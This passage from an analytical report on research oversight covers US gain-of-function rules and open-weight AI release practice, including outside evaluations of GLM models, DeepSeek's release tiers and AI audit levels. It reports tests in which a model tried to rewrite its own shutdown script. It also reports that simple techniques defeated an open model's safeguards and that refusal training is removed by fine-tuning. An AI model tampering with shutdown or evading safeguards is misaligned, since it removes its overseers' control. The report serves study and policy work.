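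Conditions in 1974 made it easier for scientists to keep to the agreement. Few laboratories could do the work, most American ones depended on the same funder, and a scientist who broke the agreement would have had trouble publishing the results. The dangers also turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and NIH later relaxed the rules. Asilomar therefore doesn't show how long scientists would have held back if the danger had been real and lasting.

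In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The halt lasted a year and gave governments and scientists time to discuss the rules. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government released new policies on 21 February 2013, about a month after the researchers ended the pause. The researchers paused voluntarily, but only after the two contested experiments were finished, and journals published both studies during the pause.

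Both pauses were promises about planned experiments, which colleagues, funders and journals can check. A scientist who resumes the work has to publish it to get any credit. No journal or rival laboratory expects an accident report, so we can learn little from the success of these pauses about whether scientists report accidents.

### From a pause to a ban

After the accidents of 2014, the White House stopped relying on voluntary restraint. In October it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions whose projects it thought were affected. Guidance in 2017 replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but only the Department of Health and Human Services set up such a review, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other departments never reported funding such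 research, which might mean that they funded none or that nobody there checked.

NIH reportedly decided that the Wuhan project fell outside both the pause and the 2017 rules. Critics say it should have been covered, while defenders say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not enhance it. When a rule depends on what researchers expect an experiment to do, the people who know most about the likely result are also the ones who want to run the experiment.

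According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the White House announced broader rules in May 2024 that would have sent more studies to special review, though they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. The rules were to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace them the day before.

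The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the order and the lack of a general federal law setting enforceable safety rules for biological laboratories. Apart from the rules on select agents, federal oversight mostly depends on federal grants, so it does not cover most privately funded work. The firm Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

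The 2025 order led to a large self-reporting exercise. In June, NIH gave grantees less than two weeks, until the end of the month, to disclose any work that met the new definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports. Staff at the infectious disease institute drew up their own list of projects, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

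Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is odd that it dominates a list of pandemic risks. Memoli had reason to distrust a list that the programme's own staff had shortened, but the full list evidently included many projects that few people would call dangerous.

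### The July 2026 policy

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

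Research falls under the ban if it meets both parts of a test. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes are:

- a more harmful agent
- weaker immunity to it, or a less effective vaccine
- resistance to treatment, or the ability to escape detection
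- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in the hosts or tissues that it infects
- a host population that is more susceptible to it
- the re-creation of an extinct or eradicated agent

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts would expect to have a "non-trivial" likelihood of producing one of these outcomes. Agencies can fund it only after a new independent review body recommends it as falling outside the ban. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and restricts it in other countries with weak oversight. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a barred country or institution.

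Scientists must assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing, and their institution must certify it. A scientist whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years. Institutions must also report each year on similar work that they fund from other sources. The review body may audit up to 25% of the written assurances that a project is not dangerous.

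Even with these penalties, a laboratory may lose less by hiding a result than by reporting it. Suppose that reporting a result ends a project worth 1 unit to the laboratory, that hiding it risks a loss of 10 units, and that the chance of discovery is 5%. The average loss from hiding it is then 0.5 units, half the loss from reporting it, and hiding it is worse only if the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. An audit of proposals might not catch even 10% of hidden results, because it checks what scientists planned, not what later happened in the laboratory. Most scientists are more honest than this model assumes, and the rule is meant for the minority who aren't.

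The timetable is less clear than the ban. Agencies had 90 days from 20 July to create the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, making the deadlines 18 October and 17 November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the start. But another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, until 16 January 2027, which is also when institutions must have their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ties the end of the 2025 suspension to both the guidance and the review body, so a delay to either prolongs it. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused.

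### What scientists object to

The sharpest criticism concerns the policy's wording. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, but he said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious diseases. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* instead presents the wording as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones.

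Lipsitch's objection matters for reporting. Earlier rules applied to a list of pathogens, which anyone could check. The new one applies to every biological agent and depends on a judgement about consequences, and scientists can be punished for failing to recognise that it covers their work. Cautious scientists will probably report too much or avoid the subject, and confident ones will decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. A broad definition does have the advantage of covering new dangers that aren't yet on any list.

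The American Society for Microbiology argues that the banned categories are so broad that stopping the work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead. Scientists for Science made much the same case in 2014. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap is that nobody has had the job of collecting all the incidents and calculating an accident rate. The new review body will assess proposals and doesn't have that job either.

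Critics of the ban tend to overlook that if an experiment never takes place, nobody has to rely on the scientists running it to notice and report an escape. But the ban covers only federally funded research, so privately funded and foreign laboratories can continue. This is a serious limit, because the public's safety depends on the least careful laboratory. The White House acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. Senators have proposed a permanent board to review risky research, but it would also cover only federally funded work.

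### The duty to report accidents

The 24-hour rule in the July policy covers research that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, not spills or infected workers. Those fall mainly under NIH's older guidelines, which require institutions to report significant accidents within 30 days, and immediately if someone has clearly been exposed at biosafety level 2 or may have been exposed at level 3 or 4. The guidelines apply only to NIH-supported institutions and only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A worker's infection with an unmodified strain may therefore never appear in NIH's records.

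NIH proposed to change this on 19 August 2026. The draft, which NIH (2026) compares with the present rules, would extend the duty to toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or suspected laboratory infection, any release that could endanger the community, and every incident at levels 3 and 4. They would all use the same form, so their reports could be added up. NIH took comments until 19 October.

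Including suspected infections is an improvement, because few of the infections in Pike's review began with an accident that anyone had noticed. But to calculate accident rates, NIH would need the hours that people spend working with each kind of agent, which a common form doesn't supply. NIH would also need to test how many accidents go unreported, and nobody has yet tried on laboratories the kind of unannounced check that Kevin Esvelt's team carried out on DNA suppliers.

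## Is there time to act after release? The record of open-weight AI

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas laboratory staff can often contain an accident if they report it quickly, and a company can stop selling a drug when it learns of a dangerous side effect. For open-weight AI, the claim that a community of researchers will catch problems in time therefore depends mostly on the fourth condition, waiting. Somebody has to find the problem before release, and the developer has to hold back the weights because of it.

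### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation showed that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found the same faults in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have offered a better version, but it couldn't have made anyone stop using the faulty one.

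Developers of closed models also run protections on their own servers, such as filters that screen requests and answers. These don't come with the weights. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but users can remove it. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with and without the provider's server-side filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. An evaluator who tested only the hosted version would have seen less than a third as many attempts as someone running a downloaded copy without the filters.

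Copies of open models spread quickly. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed 410,074 downloads in a single month, or about 13,700 a day. At that pace, there would be nearly 290,000 downloads in the three weeks an outsider might need to report a fault. Many downloads are repeats or automatic, so the number of users is smaller. Correcting a fault is also slow. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the host of a closed model can repair it for everyone, whereas a repaired open model helps only those who switch to it.

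The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's supercomputing centre have a partial remedy for this in their open model Apertus. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that people must accept a usage policy before they download the model, and the team can then send them updates. Direct warnings sped up repairs after Heartbleed, so a list of users is worth having. But updates won't reach people who got the model from a third party, or persuade those who want the faulty version.

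The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and the German site KIberblick calls the hardware it needs a brutal hurdle. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But renting the hardware is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

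### What developers tested before they published

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss went further than most. OpenAI reports in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that it trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models do. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

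Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So the decision depended partly on o3 being safe enough to serve as the baseline, a judgement OpenAI had made itself.

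Z.ai's next two models show why a developer should ask how much more capable a model could become. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. In the company's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai published the two sets of weights 73 days apart. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had the same starting point, though few people have Z.ai's computing power and training tasks. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 as released would have learned what it could do in June, but much less about what it could do after further training by August.

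*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, names four outside organisations that had early access to its Inkling models before their publication in 2026. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran its own tests in text, images and audio and in 17 languages, and carried out a worst-case fine-tuning study like OpenAI's.

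This division of labour resembles the best row in the table of 200 testers, where each method has its own blind spot. But only one organisation covered each subject, so if FAR.AI's method couldn't detect some biological danger, none of the other three was looking for it.

The Apertus team tested its newer models by hand before release in nine areas, including weapons, offensive hacking, health advice and the defamation of private people. It also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the models. This lets outsiders check some things they can't check in most open-weight models, such as whether the training data contained dangerous material, instead of having to guess from the model's behavior what it was trained on.

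At the other extreme, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with results for coding and general ability but none for cyberattacks, resistance to attackers who try to take over the model, or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests in private. Even when developers describe a precaution, they often give few details. Casper and colleagues discuss filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Several groups have reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons this way, but an attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to say why, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it.

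Clean results have limits too. David Krueger, a professor at the Canadian AI institute Mila, told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. That is right if "show" means prove, but a clean result still makes danger less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the test catches a danger that is present. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. If a test would reveal that ability 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If the test would reveal it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Nobody has published catch rates for the tests that developers run on open-weight models, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

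### What outsiders found, and when

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers they controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and appeared on CAISI's website on 17 July.

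The assessment filled most of the gaps that Z.ai had left. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its skill at cyberattacks matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

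Some of the news was good. CAISI tried 31 publicly known methods of hijacking the model, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and none of them worked. CAISI also corrected a claim by the developer, Z.ai, that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private programming test that Z.ai could not have trained on, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model.

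This was careful work, and it supports the argument that openness lets outsiders examine a model. But it could not inform the decision to publish GLM-5.2, because the weights had already been public for three weeks. CAISI was faster with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced two weeks before publishing it, but CAISI's results still came too late to affect the release.

| Outside assessment | Published | Days after the weights |
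|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | 20 |
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | 29 September 2026 | 32 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, measures the gap between open and closed models. That gap gives defenders with early access to the best closed models time to repair their systems before everyone has the same abilities. AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and almost seven months before it on the simulated attack. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

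AISI cautioned that these figures didn't predict how quickly open models would match the large jump closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open model GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 successes for Mythos Preview, according to a summary by Blanco (2026) on the Donweb company blog. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

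Defenders used the delay before open models caught up to find flaws, but it was far too short to fix most of them. Fasano and colleagues say that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By 2 November, two months after anybody could download a model with similar skills, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

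### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During the delay, it gave selected security partners controlled access. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and wrote in its description of the model that skill at cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected". A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

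Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model while it worked and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen on the company's servers, so only the refusal training went out with the weights, and users can remove it. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release, Axios reported.

The weights appeared on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. According to KIberblick, Z.ai did not use the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. A licence can deter companies that fear being sued, but it has little effect on criminals. The model's Hugging Face page lists many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything in response.

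CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 using the public weights. Suppose that outside testers with early access have the same chance of finding a given problem each day and take 22 days on average. Delaying release by 14 days would give them a 47% chance of finding it, and delaying by 44 days would raise that to 86%. For Z.ai, 44 days is more than half the time between versions, so the longer delay would set it back a good deal unless its competitors waited as well.

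The hold was still useful because it gave Z.ai's partners a two-week head start and set an example for other Chinese developers. But it was a weak test of whether a company will wait for results before scaling up, because Z.ai had fixed the date before the testing was complete. A company prepared to wait for results would have to say which results would make it extend the hold.

### Added risk, and added to what

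Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to what existing open-weight models already posed. It didn't claim that the model was harmless. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the extra danger a new model brings beyond what is already available. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss.

The idea makes sense for a single decision. If an attacker can already download a better model, withholding a worse one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of something useful. Zhang notes that the comparison is hard in practice because people have to agree on what is already available.

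This rule can go wrong when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose every developer accepts a release that adds no more than 10% to the danger from the strongest open model. Ten such releases in a row could make the danger 2.6 times as great (1.1^10) without any developer breaking the rule. A developer that ignores the rule raises the baseline in one step, and everyone else may then publish up to the new level. The least careful developer therefore influences what the careful ones consider acceptable.

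DeepSeek combined relative and absolute standards in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. The company approves online use and publication of the weights separately, so a model approved for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download. Staff place the model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

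| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of whether the model comes near DeepSeek's red lines, protective measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis confirms a margin of safety, and the committee approves |

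*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect it online. This corrects the mistake of testing only the hosted version. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone publication, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says.

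The baseline problem partly affects the tiers too. Since GLM-5.3 came out, a DeepSeek model slightly worse than it at cyberattacks counts as L1 in that area and needs no red-line analysis. A year earlier, the same model would have been ahead of every closed system and counted as L3. The tier also depends on which test the staff choose. In Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% and 83.6%) but was far behind both on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78% and 76.5%). Under DeepSeek's rules, GLM-5.3 could be L3 on the first measure and L2 on the second.

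DeepSeek's staff record the margin of safety internally. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and hasn't promised to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from departments such as safety and legal but also from product and operations, and can invite outside experts. The team that evaluates safety must be independent of the team that manages releases, which is a useful precaution. Future model descriptions must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish, which will give outsiders something to check but no power to object before release.

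Thinking Machines proposes widening access to its more capable models in steps. For example, it might offer a model through its own servers under monitoring, then let customers fine-tune it there, and give vetted defenders special access. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Every step before the last is reversible, and real users try the model before anyone can keep a copy. In a November 2026 framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, Tse and colleagues note that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They conclude that open-weight developers should act on warning signs earlier than closed ones do.

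Even that framework leaves out loss of control, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. But Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, reported at about the same time that the DeepSeek model tampered with its shutdown script more than three times as often in a test without filters, which a downloaded copy lacks. One test of one model doesn't settle the matter, and rewriting a script in a test is far from escaping control. Still, the result is the sort of evidence that, according to the framework, would lead to adding the topic.

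### Anthropic's warning and the replies

The sharpest dispute so far is over GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote on 29 September that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They judged that the model significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, and acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

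The model's ability to build complete attacks matters more than the figures on safeguards, because anyone running the model privately can remove its safeguards. A stronger refusal rate would have slowed down few attackers except careless ones. CAISI supports Anthropic on the broad point that the model can build such attacks. Its assessment of 17 September described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

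OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already warned on 17 August that open models with cyber skills near the best available would speed up the growth of threats. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, responds that the danger may be smaller than the alarm suggests. It cites a joint evaluation in July in which the American and British institutes tested another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is little evidence about later models. GLM-5.3 came out weeks later and, in Z.ai's own tests, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2%.

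According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. How much it tells us depends on how long such an attack would take to happen and come to light. If an attack were certain to come eventually and this took six months on average, there would be only a 19% chance of seeing one in the first 39 days, so the absence of one would be weak evidence. After a year the chance would be about 87%, and the absence of one would be much stronger evidence. Attackers who run their own copy leave no records with the developer, which makes attribution slower. However, attackers began to exploit Heartbleed within a day of its announcement, so quick attacks are possible when the tools are easy to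 use.

A Newsroom America article on the warning (2026) presents the wider dispute as one between Dario Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. It also quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power. Her argument doesn't depend on GLM-5.3 being safe.

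Almost everybody in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, which Webster notes now compete with cheaper open ones that customers can run themselves. In AISI's tests, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the Claude model was more capable. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Z.ai's investors expect its models to spread. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

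The claims may still be true, and some can be checked. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat Anthropic's tests on GLM-5.3, because the weights are public. The comparison with Mythos Preview is harder for outsiders to repeat, because Anthropic controls who may use that model.

### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider's finding stopped the release of these open-weight models. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run its own tests. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back after noticing the model's abilities in its own work, then published it on schedule. Four outside organisations examined Inkling before its release, and Thinking Machines released it because it saw no material added risk. CAISI published its results 31 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 20 days after the release of GLM-5.3.

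Outside findings may have influenced the release that came next. CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 would help to build attacks, and in August Z.ai announced extra protections for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek published its policy about a week after Concordia AI's result on the shutdown script. The timing is consistent with outside influence in both cases, but Z.ai gave its own discovery as the reason for the protections. DeepSeek's policy runs to 12 pages and sets up a committee, so the company had probably begun work on it well before Concordia AI published.

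The public record may leave out some successes. If a tester privately persuades a company to abandon a model, neither has much reason to announce it. Early testers may also have found nothing serious enough to justify stopping a release. A developer could settle the question by publishing what its outside testers recommended and what it did in response.

The clearest case of outside evaluation changing a release is still GPT-4o, where OpenAI could undo its update because the model was closed. Developers of closed models can also delay training. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Each company made its own decision and could reverse it the next day.

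Unlike outside testers, a government might be able to make developers wait for a review before they release a model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see China moving towards a system that would leave basic models unrestricted, put the most advanced ones through a security review before release and keep the most sensitive inside the country. But a security review can also protect a state's own advantage, and keeping a model in China for that reason would not make it safer for the people who use it there.

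## What evidence would let an outsider check the claim

Anyone, even without technical knowledge, can ask a developer what its outside testers recommended before a release. Each of the four conditions should leave documents that a patient, journalist or legislator could ask to see, and a refusal to show them is also informative.

| Condition | What to ask for | Answer that should lower confidence |
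|---|---|---|
| People look | The testers' names, hours, access and funding, and whether anyone could block publication | "Hundreds of researchers have used it" |
| They find the problem | The share of planted faults they caught, their false alarms, and the smallest harm their tests could detect | "We found no evidence of harm", with no sample size |
| They report it | A list of tests made before the results were known, incident counts with totals, and protection for people who report | A count of incidents without a total |
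| Scale-up waits | The result that would stop the release, the person who can stop it, and a time when someone did | A release date fixed before testing ended |

### Hours, access and money

Tse and colleagues list a "broader evaluator pool" among the benefits of open weights and write that it can identify critical safety flaws. To check this for a particular model, an outsider would need to know how many people in the pool tested it, for how long and with what equipment, none of which can be learned from the number of downloads.

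Access also matters, because an outsider who can only query a finished product will miss things that the training records would reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits in which independent experts use non-public information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
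|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, records of incidents and decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
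| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus hardware inspections and surprise visits by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

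When a company announces that independent auditors have examined its model, it helps to know which assurance level they worked at. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the developer's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules, which would be evidence about whether the developer waited when those rules required it, as well as about what the tests found.

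Auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit. In financial auditing, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under this limit because there are few leading AI developers. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House's 2026 safety accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its income from each.

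AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI, prohibits payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still want next year's contract, so Brundage and colleagues wanted the field to find ways to pay auditors other than through the company they audit, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026.

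Useful disclosure can be short. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and a dozen other contributors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report advising on how to carry out California's AI safety law, lists the contributors who have changed jobs since they worked on it. One is now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

### The smallest harm a test could detect

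A report that testers found nothing means little unless it includes the number of attempts they made. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts to make a model produce a working attack are compatible with a success rate of up to 1%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten successes. A developer should therefore publish this upper limit on the success rate with the result.

The limit is valid only if testers recognise successes, and the best way to check that is to plant faults and measure how many they catch. Measured catch rates range from about a quarter for individual journal reviewers to over 95% for DNA screening tools, so an outsider can't assume that an unmeasured rate is high.

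Reporting standards make missing details easier to notice. The CONSORT statement, first published in 1996, sets out what reports of randomised trials should include, such as how the researchers chose the number of patients. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers how testers built and graded the tasks and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety will need openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

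### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams examine the same product without comparing notes, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, as it does for people searching open-source code. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a later catch has marks.

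Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the faults, its own 30 are 30% of the total, which is therefore about

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults out of an estimated total of 100, so about 42 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the teams shared so few faults. If they had shared 8 instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 150, and with 16 it would have been 75.

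The estimate can be far too low because both teams tend to find the easy faults. Suppose the product contains 200 faults, 40 easy and 160 hard, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 24 easy and 16 hard faults, or 40 in all. About 16 faults will be on both lists, 14 of them easy, so the formula gives 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, half the true number. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither team's method can detect, which is another reason to choose a second team that works differently from the first.

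If the teams divide the work, the estimated total will be too high. When Carlini and colleagues searched software with Mythos Preview, they told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file so that the copies wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but the copies' lists would barely overlap, so the formula would give an enormous total. An outsider who sees such an estimate should ask how the teams divided the work and whether they saw each other's results.

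### Registering tests before the results are known

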